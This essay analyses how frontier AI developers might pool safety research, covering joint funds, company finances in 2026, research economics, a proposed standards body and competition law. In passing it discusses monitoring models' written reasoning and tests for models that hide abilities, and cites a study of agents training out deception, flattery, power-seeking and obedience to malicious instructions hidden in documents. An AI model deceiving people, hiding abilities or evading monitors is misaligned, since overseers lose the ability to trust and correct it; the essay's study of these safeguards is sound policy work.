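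Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra model was writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI said it hadn't intended. If so, a developer can lose part of the safeguard that written reasoning provides without deciding to give it up, which is a good argument for the regular measurements that the joint paper requested.

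Endorsement by so many groups creates a risk if they come to depend on the same safeguard. Suppose a developer has two independent safeguards, a filter and monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and each misses 20% of dangerous actions. Together they miss 4%. If the models stop writing out their reasoning, only the filter still works, and the share missed rises to 20%. The same happens at every developer that relies on these safeguards and whose models make the same change.

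It is not clear that the paper narrowed research. Suppose 100 researchers are divided equally among five approaches, one of which is monitoring, for an evenness score of 5. If five researchers leave each of the other four approaches to work on monitoring, the score drops to 4. If 20 new researchers join monitoring instead, the score still drops, to 4.5, although every other approach has as many people as before. So a growing share of papers about monitoring wouldn't prove that it had drawn people away from other approaches. To tell, one would have to know what the new researchers would otherwise have been doing.

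### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, announced the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. It started with more than $10 million for researchers outside the companies. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first, and the Forum later took over.

The fund's first purpose was to pay for new evaluations and for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangerous abilities. Later calls for proposals covered biological and cyber risks, AI agents and synthetic content such as faked images. In late 2025 the fund announced eleven projects on these subjects, and it seems to have given them roughly $5 million, about half of its original sum. That would average about $450,000 per project.

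These topics are close to what developers already do, since every frontier developer tests its models for biological and cyber risks before release. The fund could therefore remove duplication by having one outside team build a test for all four founders. But each developer may want to keep its test for dangerous biological knowledge secret and adapt it to its own model, in which case the shared test would add to the private ones rather than replace them.

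### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several charitable and public funders. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million pledged by OpenAI. By then the project had chosen its first 60 grants, in eight countries, and planned a second round. Even if the first round had used the full £27 million, the average grant would have been only £450,000.

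The project invited proposals from a much wider set of fields than the AI Safety Fund did. The table sorts the two funds' requested topics by approach. It does not show where the money went.

| Approach | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Yes, the main focus | Yes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | Not a main focus |
| Monitoring | Partly, through work on agents | Yes |
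| Training methods | No | Yes |
| Interpretability | No | Yes |
| Mathematical theory, including cryptography, complexity theory and game theory | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for the range of approaches. Safety by design would need results of this kind, such as a proof of what a weak supervisor can verify about a stronger system. Individual companies have little reason to fund safety by design, but several funders can share a risk that none would take alone.

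A list of fields also works like the rule that pool members must nominate different approaches. A committee that sets aside some money for each field will fund cryptography even if its members expect more from interpretability.

The committee can also compare applications and spot two teams proposing the same project, which neither team could do. It can't detect a project that repeats a developer's unpublished work, but the contributing companies could tell it in confidence when they have already done a proposed study. They would have to reveal that the work exists, but not its findings.

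Contributions don't necessarily increase total safety spending. If OpenAI paid its £5.6 million by cutting its own evaluations, total spending would have stayed the same and the range of approaches would probably have widened. If the money was new, both would have increased. The companies haven't said which happened.

### The size of the funds

Both funds are small by the standards of frontier developers. The Alignment Project's £27 million was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's pledge, which OpenAI also announced as $7.5 million. Together with the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million, the total is about $46 million, spread over several years and partly paid by governments and charities.

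Developers don't publish how many dollars they spend on safety, so an exact comparison with the two funds isn't possible. But a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research computing and devotes 6% of it to safety, Anthropic's estimated share, would spend $60 million a year on safety computing alone. That is more than the total announced for the two funds across all years.

Cutting every duplicate project from the funds' grants would therefore save the industry very little. The grants could affect the range of approaches much more than their size suggests, because £450,000 helps an approach with no funding more than it helps a crowded one. The same sum would pay for only a small addition to a large developer's interpretability work.

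### Staff and computing budgets

None of these projects merged the developers' safety teams or computing budgets. In the 2025 exchange, each company paid for its own tests. The joint paper needed its authors' time but no shared laboratory, and the funds pay people outside the companies. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes the cooperation that OpenAI announced in September 2026 as steps to address safety issues with its competitors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body. This would be a separate organisation.

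Researchers from different developers sometimes work on the same study. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led a project involving researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. The team wrote more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two principles, such as being helpful and respecting a rule, and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in the document that describes how a model should behave.

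A study like this needs no shared budget, and any developer can use the scenarios on its own model. It also shows how much a pool could miss by testing only one member's model and assuming that the rest behave the same way. Running the same scenarios on every model takes little computing time. Most of the expense is in writing them, which is also the work the developers could most easily do once for everyone.

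## What a shortage of cash changes

Joint tests and common funds cost developers little, and most safety research still depends on each company's own budget. In late 2026, OpenAI struggled to raise money while Anthropic completed a record share sale. A shortage of cash changes the case for pooling because it changes what developers would do without a pool. If two developers can each afford a project, they may cover more approaches by working separately. If neither can afford one alone, pooling may be the only way to continue any of their work, though they will probably pursue fewer approaches than before.

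### Developers' finances in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It gave them until 30 October to commit, and some decided to invest less than planned, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). OpenAI then lowered its target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that by 2 December the company had raised about $11 billion and postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) reports that investors disliked how little they could see of the company's accounts and how fast it was spending.

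Press reports give two figures for OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the lower figure, $10.9 billion, excludes $2.6 billion of pay in company shares. Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Neither figure measures how much cash OpenAI used. Paying staff in shares, for example, adds to the loss but uses no cash.

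Anthropic's share sale first raised $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

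| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| New money from investors since September | About $11 billion | About $118 billion, before fees |

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it raised. Its filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic also expects to make $150 billion to $175 billion of computing payments outside that total (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). The money it raised would cover the first year's commitments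 more than one and a half times, but only about 13% of the total. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It isn't short of cash now, but could be within a few years if its revenue stops growing.

Google DeepMind's money comes from Google, which has large businesses outside AI research and could afford to buy shares in a rival. The lab doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund it, though Google could still decide to spend less on it.

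OpenAI is therefore the only one of the three that was clearly short of cash in early December. It was short compared with its own plans, but it could still raise $11 billion. As far as public reports show, it hasn't cut its safety research because of the smaller funding round.

Pooling safety research would barely reduce a shortage of this size. Suppose OpenAI spent $10 billion a year on computing for research and gave 6% of it to safety, the share Anthropic estimated for itself. A pool that halved this $600 million would save $300 million a year, which would cover about two and a half days of OpenAI's operating losses, even using the lower figure for those losses. The better reason to pool in a shortage is to protect the research. If managers told every team to halve its costs, a safety team might have to give up a project that it could keep by sharing the cost.

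### Two approaches after a budget cut

In the earlier example, approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.3, independently. Now suppose each project costs 1, and the first developer would choose A and the second B. The table shows the chance that at least one approach works, assuming that a pool with a single favourite picks A.

| Safety budgets | Working separately | Pool that backs one favourite | Pool that runs all it can afford |
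|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.50 or 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full budgets, the developers do better working separately than in a pool that backs one favourite approach. If both budgets fall by half, neither developer can start a project alone, and the same pool raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.5. The cuts make pooling the better arrangement even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The pool saves A, which neither developer could now pursue alone, but it can't also run B, so only one of the two approaches that were running before the cuts survives.

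The second row is closest to late 2026, when one developer was short of cash and another wasn't. Together they have 1.5, which buys only one project. If the developer with the full budget already prefers A, the pool only divides the cost and adds nothing to the chance of success. If it prefers B, the pool raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, provided the poorer developer can persuade it to switch. Either way, 0.5 is left over, half the price of the missing approach, so a grant of 0.5 from a government or charity would raise the chance to 0.65. The grant would work equally well if it went straight to the poorer developer, without any pooling.

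In the last row, cash is so short that even the pool can't pay for a project. If two developers have equal budgets, pooling makes a project affordable only when each has at least half the project's cost but less than all of it.

The reversal also depends on a project being all or nothing. If half the money instead buys half the chance of success, the developers working separately after the shock would have a chance of 0.25 with A and 0.15 with B, or about 0.36 that at least one works. The pool would still do better by putting everything into A, but its advantage would be 0.14 rather than 0.5. If research has diminishing returns, so that half the money buys about 71% of the chance, the separate developers reach 0.49 and the pool's advantage almost disappears. In a shortage, a pool is therefore most useful for projects with a high minimum cost, such as training interpretability tools on every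 layer of a large model, and least useful for research that a team can do on a smaller scale.

A pool can also return later to the approach it dropped. If each developer has 0.5 a year, the pool can run A in the first year and B in the second, while two developers saving separately could not start either until the second year. Both arrangements reach a 0.65 chance of success by the end of that year, but the pool has A's result a year earlier. If A works and one solution is enough, the pool can cancel B, which lowers the average cost from 2 to 1.5. However, safety research often needs more than one working safeguard, and a pool that always cancels B when A works will not have a spare.

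### How firms change their research when money is short

Studies of other industries suggest that a shortage of cash cuts research most at young firms and pushes research towards less risky ideas. None of these studies covered AI safety.

Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied how research spending at 1,347 listed American high-technology firms moved with the cash they earned and the money they raised by selling shares from 1990 to 2004, after allowing for each firm's research spending the year before. Lenders are usually reluctant to fund research because they can't seize and resell an unfinished idea, so these firms relied on earnings and share sales. Both sources made a clear difference to research spending at firms listed for 15 years or less, but neither did at firms listed for longer. The effects at the younger firms were large enough to explain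 most of the boom in American research spending in the 1990s.

By that measure, Anthropic is a very young firm, OpenAI hasn't listed, and Google is mature. OpenAI's research is therefore the most likely of the three to shrink if investors hold back. Good prospects can raise both a firm's share sales and its research, so the estimates depend on how well Brown and his co-authors separated the effect of prospects from that of share sales. They also measured total research, which could fall without any change in the proportion that goes to safety.

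In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), the economists Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf compared American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, some in years when investors were funding many companies and some in quieter years. Start-ups from the busy years were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market were worth more on their first day of trading than those from quieter years, and had more patents and more citations to those patents. Carelessness alone shouldn't have produced better survivors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that plentiful money leads investors to try riskier and more original ideas, partly because it makes experiments cheaper.

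An invented example shows why. Suppose a first test of a new safety approach costs 0.2 and has a 30% chance of looking promising. Finishing the work then costs another 0.8 and produces something worth 2. If q is the chance that the second payment will be available, the expected gain from starting is

0.3 × q × (2 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 0.36q − 0.2.

When money is plentiful and q is 0.9, the gain is about 0.12 and the test goes ahead. If a shortage lowers q to 0.5, the gain falls to −0.02 and nobody runs the test, although the approach is as good as before. Established methods are less affected because they don't need an initial test. A pool could counter this by setting aside the second payment in advance, even if each member still paid for its own first test.

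*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2022) examines a sudden gain in cash rather than a loss. In 2003, the United States passed a law adding prescription drug coverage for older people to Medicare, its public health insurance. The law made some drugs already on the market more profitable, especially those that older people used and that had years of patent protection left. Companies that happened to own such drugs received extra money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their new ideas.

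Krieger and his co-authors measured novelty by comparing the chemical structure of each new drug candidate with earlier ones. For example, if two molecules each contain ten chemical fragments and share five, they have 15 different fragments between them, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. A candidate is novel if its similarity to every earlier candidate is low. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval, but the patents behind them were worth more. Companies that gained more from the Medicare law went on to develop more novel drugs.

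Of the studies, this one is the most relevant to the question of range, because it measures how unusual each project is. It suggests that even large companies avoid unusual projects when they have less cash. However, losing money may not have exactly the opposite effect of gaining it. A company can quickly stop taking on new projects, but it may hesitate to end one that is half finished.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti used American patents to study a much deeper shock, the Great Depression, in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (2023). They compared how patenting changed after the Depression began in places it hit harder and places it hit less hard. Patents by independent inventors fell sharply in the harder-hit places and stayed low, mostly because the inventors had lost access to finance. Large firms there produced more patents, and some of the independent inventors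 went to work for them.

An earlier version of the research, *Crisis Innovation* (2020), found the drop in independent inventors' patents in every major field of technology. The patents they still produced were better on average, so the total number of later citations to their patents didn't visibly fall. On that evidence, the crisis removed many weak ideas, and the loss of influential work was smaller than the fall in patents suggests. But neither citations nor patent counts can show whether the surviving ideas were as varied as before.

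If AI funding shrank in the same way, small companies and independent safety researchers would probably suffer first, and some would join frontier developers. The developers might then do more safety research while the field as a whole tried fewer approaches.

Firms might also work together when cash is short, as Dirk Czarnitzki and Hanna Hottenrott (2012) argue in *Collaborative R&D as a Strategy to Attenuate Financing Constraints*. A firm that shares costs needs less cash for the same project, so its research should depend less on its latest earnings. It is hard to tell whether collaboration reduces this dependence, because partners may prefer firms whose finances are already secure. A developer short of cash has more reason than others to look for a partner, but it also has less to offer.

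### Where the freed money goes

If a pool saves money, a developer short of cash will be tempted to spend the savings on serving customers, who pay straight away, before funding other safety work or capability research.

Much of the saving would also come as spare chips instead of money. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its computing under multi-year contracts, long before using it. If a joint project frees a tenth of a developer's safety chips, the developer still pays the same amount for them. It gets cash only by selling the extra capacity to customers or by using the chips in place of others it would have rented. Renting less could matter to Anthropic, which blamed expensive short-term computing for most of its third-quarter loss.

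Gan's November 2026 paper examines where a developer should find more computing power for safety research. In its model, a developer splits its chips among capability research, safety research and customers over 18 months, while AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. More safety research lowers the chance of losing control of the AI. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now. Taking them from capability research delays both better models and the day when the research chips can serve customers.

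In Gan's main example, if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing once that capability research is finished, the extra safety computing should come from customers' share. If they could use less, some should come from capability research as well.

The answer also depends on the share of computing that capability research starts with. If that share is above about 64%, capability research is the better source of extra safety computing, however much computing customers could use later. Anthropic's filing shows that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety computing should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

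Gan takes the number of chips as given and leaves out prices, so the model doesn't cover a developer that is running out of money. Adding cash to the model would probably strengthen the case for taking chips from capability research rather than from customers, since taking them from customers loses revenue at once. But investors may fund a company mainly for its next AI model, so slowing capability research could make the shortage of cash worse.

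The model's formula for safety learning gives a rough idea of what is at stake in a pool. If s is the share of computing that goes to safety, and 5% is the starting point, safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%).

Suppose two developers have been doing identical safety work and a pool lets each do it with half the chips. If they keep the freed chips in safety research, the effect is like doubling s, and learning speeds up by 21%. If they move the chips elsewhere, learning continues at the old rate.

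But if their work wasn't really duplicated and a manager merged two different approaches by mistake, losing half the useful computing would slow learning by about 15%. Gan considers only increases in the safety share, so this last estimate uses the formula outside the range the paper considers. The first ½ in the formula also reflects an assumption that half of all safety learning needs no computing of its own. If all of it did, the figures would be 41% faster and 29% slower.

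Developers could promise to keep the savings in safety research, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether they did. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and even its 6% estimate for safety relied on best-effort labels. A company could also relabel a capability project as safety research and claim to have kept its promise. The accord on advanced AI that six companies made with the White House in September 2026 sets no minimum for safety computing, according to Gan.

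A promise is easier to check if it names the second project in advance. Two developers that merge their tests for hidden abilities could agree in the same contract to start a particular interpretability study, with a start date, a budget and a public report. Outsiders could then see whether the study existed without auditing every chip.

### Replacing staff with computing

AI systems that do safety research could ease a shortage of cash by making each project cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents fix one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, flattery and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program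 scored the result, and the agent then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of chips for training. One person working the permitted eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200.

For each of the seven faults on which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, since the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is still strong evidence that agents can do this kind of work cheaply.

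In the two-approach example, halving the cost of a project would undo the effect of halving the budgets. Each developer could again afford its favourite approach, and the two would reach 0.65 without pooling their money. Cheap automated research therefore weakens the case for merging teams in a shortage, at least for faults that a benchmark can measure.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended work in which nobody can easily score the answer. A proof that a weak supervisor can control a stronger system, for example, has no score that an agent could improve every half hour. Such projects would cost as much as before. A developer with little cash might drop them and have agents work on measurable faults instead, which would produce more results from a narrower range of approaches.

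Every agent also posted its results and code to a common forum, so the experiment resembles a small pool. The forum was meant to stop the agents from repeating each other's work. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a test on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

The agents' ideas were often alike. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and of those for reducing power-seeking, 95% taught it to prefer one answer to another. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the research papers the agents had read, so sharing results may not have been the cause. Across the ten faults, the variety of methods fell only slightly while the scores kept rising.

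The agents became more original under a simple rule that let them test only methods another AI judged new enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for flattery, and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. A pool could therefore add variety at very little cost, but some of the new methods would be worse.

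Automation also shifts what safety research needs from salaries to mostly chips, which the developer may already have bought. This helps a developer with plenty of computing power and little cash, but it makes safety research compete even more directly with customers for the same chips. Managers might also find it easier to switch off agents for a quarter than to dismiss a team of researchers.

A weaker agent can also provide a stronger model's safety training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. If similar results hold for more than the ten faults tested, a developer could save far more by automating its own safety training than by sharing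 the work with a rival.

### When a member stops paying

A pool that forms because its members are short of cash is likely to have a member stop paying. Suppose two developers each have 0.5 and split the cost of A, which is 1. Halfway through, each has spent 0.25, and one stops paying. Finishing A takes another 0.5, but the remaining developer has only 0.25, so the project ends and both lose what they have spent. If the pool funds only one approach, a single default can end all of its research.

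A pool running both approaches is safer. If each developer starts with 1, the pool has spent 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B by the halfway point. If one developer then leaves, the other has 0.5 left, enough to finish either project. It would drop B and finish A, the better approach, for a 0.5 chance of success. Had the two worked separately, the remaining developer could have finished only its own project, which might have been B.

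A larger pool can survive a default more easily only if the other members agree in advance to cover the missed payment. Suppose each member has an independent 10% chance of being unable to pay.

| Pool | Chance that the project stops |
|---|---|
| Two members, no cover | 19% |
| Four members, no cover | 34% |
| Four members that will cover one missing share | 5% |

Unless the members agree to cover missing shares, adding members makes the project less secure, because more companies can fail. If four members pay equal shares and one stops paying, each of the others has to pay a third more than it planned. They need to agree to this at the start, because agreement is hard to get later. Most of SEMATECH's members, for example, refused to make up for planned cuts in federal money.

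The calculation assumes that members run short at different times. A fall in the whole market could hit them all at once, and AI-linked shares dropped sharply on the day of OpenAI's October deadline. But investors' money can move from one developer to another. Landymore reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". If one developer runs short partly because another is succeeding, a pool that includes both is more likely to have a member that can pay.

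A developer without cash could instead lend researchers or let the other members test its unreleased models, which would cost it little money. It could also contribute chips, but it would lose what customers would have paid for them.

Members who pay less usually have less say. If votes follow contributions and one member pays three quarters of the cost, the pool will back that member's favourite approach. The poorer member's approach then disappears even though nobody has judged it worse. The rule of one nomination per member would prevent this if it applied regardless of how much each member paid. The richer member might object to funding a choice it disagrees with, so the rule would probably have to apply to only a limited part of the budget.

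The pool also has to decide whether a member that stops paying can still use the results. Cutting it off gives everyone a reason to keep paying. But a developer in financial trouble may be hurrying to release a product, which is when outsiders most need it to have the latest safety findings. A reasonable compromise is to let it keep using everything the pool has learned but suspend its vote on new projects until it pays again. The members should also license the results to one another from the start. Otherwise, if one went bankrupt, its creditors might try to sell its share of a safety method.

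## The proposed standards body and competition law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent shared body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set common rules for testing models and reporting accidents. Each company would still run its own safety research. Competition law in the United States and Europe leaves room for common tests and much joint research, but an agreement to slow development would carry far more legal risk.

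### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

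Hassabis wanted AI companies to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

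*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called the proposal thoughtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have his proposed standards body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

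The government's part in the plan then stalled. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, it told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. On 24 September, The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as public reports show, the body had not launched by early December.

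The proposed standards body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some of the planners doubt it has the resources to keep up. The planners also hadn't decided who would be members, though they didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers.

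Without a government overseer, the body would lack an important part of the FINRA model. A developer that disliked a test result could leave a voluntary body and stop funding it, whereas a stockbroker can't leave FINRA and keep dealing with the public. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan's enforcement powers are still unknown.

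### Common tests and pooled research

Developers can submit their models to the same test without sharing the research that would help the models pass it. If three developers use a common test for hidden abilities, each still has to find its own way to stop its model from hiding abilities. Writing the test is also research, so a body that writes tests with the developers' money would pool their work on evaluations and leave the rest of their safety research separate.

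A common certificate would save money partly by avoiding repeated checks on auditing firms. Suppose five firms want to work for all three developers, and checking one firm's skills and security costs $100,000. If each developer does its own checks, they pay for 15 in total. A common certificate requires only five, which saves $1 million.

Common tests could save more, but only if developers stopped building their own versions. If developers kept their own, as they might with tests paid for by the AI Safety Fund, a model would go through its developer's tests, CAISI's and the new body's, and testing would cost more than it does today.

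A common test can also lead developers to focus their research on whatever it measures. Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers and its model has two possible faults, A and B. Each fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and k researchers working on it reduce that chance to 20% ÷ (1 + k). The test covers only A, and a model passes if the chance of an accident from A is at most 2%.

| | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Risk from A | Risk from B | Chance of any accident |
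|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Test for A only | 9 | 1 | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |

The model that passes is almost twice as dangerous as the one that would have failed. If all three developers react the same way, they all neglect B, and the range of approaches narrows even though they haven't shared any research.

Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually, so that developers can't tune their models to the questions. Secrecy would help prevent that, but the researchers would still know that the test was about A. He also suggests updating the tests, perhaps every quarter, which would help more if the new versions covered new faults.

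He would also have the tests check for particular safeguards, including the readable reasoning that the joint paper on monitoring recommended preserving. But a developer that made its model safe in another way would get no credit for it. A test that measures how often a model deceives people would leave developers free to choose their methods. The body could also publish each model's score, not just whether it passed, because developers may aim no higher than the pass mark, as the emissions cases suggest.

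### Objections and replies

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. 李 reports a similar worry within the industry that the body could shut out competitors, especially open-source developers.

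Fixed costs are one way this could happen. If preparing models for the tests cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a developer with revenue of $200 million would spend 5%. The rules might also suit the methods that the three founders already use, so a newcomer with a different safeguard would have to pay for the founders' methods as well as its own.

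The three developers don't seem to have answered Gomez directly, but parts of the proposal address his complaint. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities. Any company whose model reached the threshold could become a "Frontier Lab". According to Claims Journal, Chris Lehane of OpenAI defended the cooperation by comparing it to that among airlines, which have long helped each other on safety.

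These replies are only partly convincing. The exemption would end just as a small developer became a serious rival, and being subject to the rules doesn't give a developer a vote on them. Gomez runs a competitor, so he has an interest in the outcome. A common test doesn't in itself raise prices or limit sales, as a cartel normally would. The charge would be much stronger if the founders kept control of the tests and large customers began to require a pass.

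FINRA's record supports the general complaint that an industry won't police itself strictly. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. Kahn reports that a consulting firm counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted a clear route to mandatory ones and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

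Industry funding adds another risk when cash is short. If three developers each pay a third of the standards body's budget, the one closest to running out of money may also be in the greatest hurry to release a model. The body would lose a third of its income by upsetting that developer. Having developers pay several years in advance would reduce this pressure.

### American law on joint research

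The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the "per se" rule, courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Someone harmed by an illegal agreement can normally sue for three times the loss.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced these risks for joint research. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that write standards in 2004. The act, now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (U.S. Congress, 1993), covers experiments, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers that signed a contract to build a test for hidden abilities would probably qualify. A court would then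 have to apply the rule of reason and consider competition in research as well as in products.

The U.S. Code's *Chapter 69—Cooperative Research* (2022) also lets partners limit the damages they might owe. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, they send the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission a written notice that names the partners and describes the venture's nature and aims. The government publishes a summary. If someone later wins a lawsuit over the activities in the notice, the partners pay for the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss.

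Whether damages are tripled can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a joint test would save two developers $10 million, but they see a 10% chance of being held liable for $50 million in losses. The expected cost is $15 million with triple damages, which is more than the test would save, but $5 million with single damages, which makes the project worthwhile.

The Act doesn't protect dividing up markets, restricting how a partner sells its products, or exchanging prices or sales figures that the research doesn't require. It also excludes most agreements that stop a partner from doing other research. If two developers pooled their work on interpretability and promised not to try anything else, the Act wouldn't protect that promise.

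The protection for standards organisations covers the organisation itself but generally not the competing companies that help write its standards. To qualify, the organisation must have open procedures, balance different interests and allow appeals. A Standards Authority controlled only by its three founders might not qualify.

### European law and the loss of rival research

European competition law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many joint research projects. According to its preamble, joint research is likely to bring the most progress when partners contribute different skills or assets.

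Competitors get the exemption automatically only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably exceed that for the most capable models. A joint project between them wouldn't automatically be illegal, but they would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm.

The European Commission or a national authority can withdraw the regulation's exemption if an agreement would substantially restrict competition in innovation. The regulation doesn't require a fixed number of rival research efforts to remain, but an authority could use this power if it learned that a pool had absorbed the only teams working on a problem.

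Partners also lose the exemption if they ban each other from research in unrelated fields, or from research in the same field after the joint project ends. But they can agree not to compete with the project while it is running. Two developers working jointly on approach A could agree that neither would try approach B, if A and B belonged to the same field. The American Act gives no special protection to such a promise unless the partners need it to protect confidential information or the venture's results.

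Under guidelines issued in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, American antitrust agencies presumed joint research to be lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that this rule would have helped frontier developers. The rule would also have protected the range of approaches poorly, because three outside teams all working on one approach would have satisfied it even if the pool had closed the only team working on another.

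### Felstead's forms of collaboration and reforms

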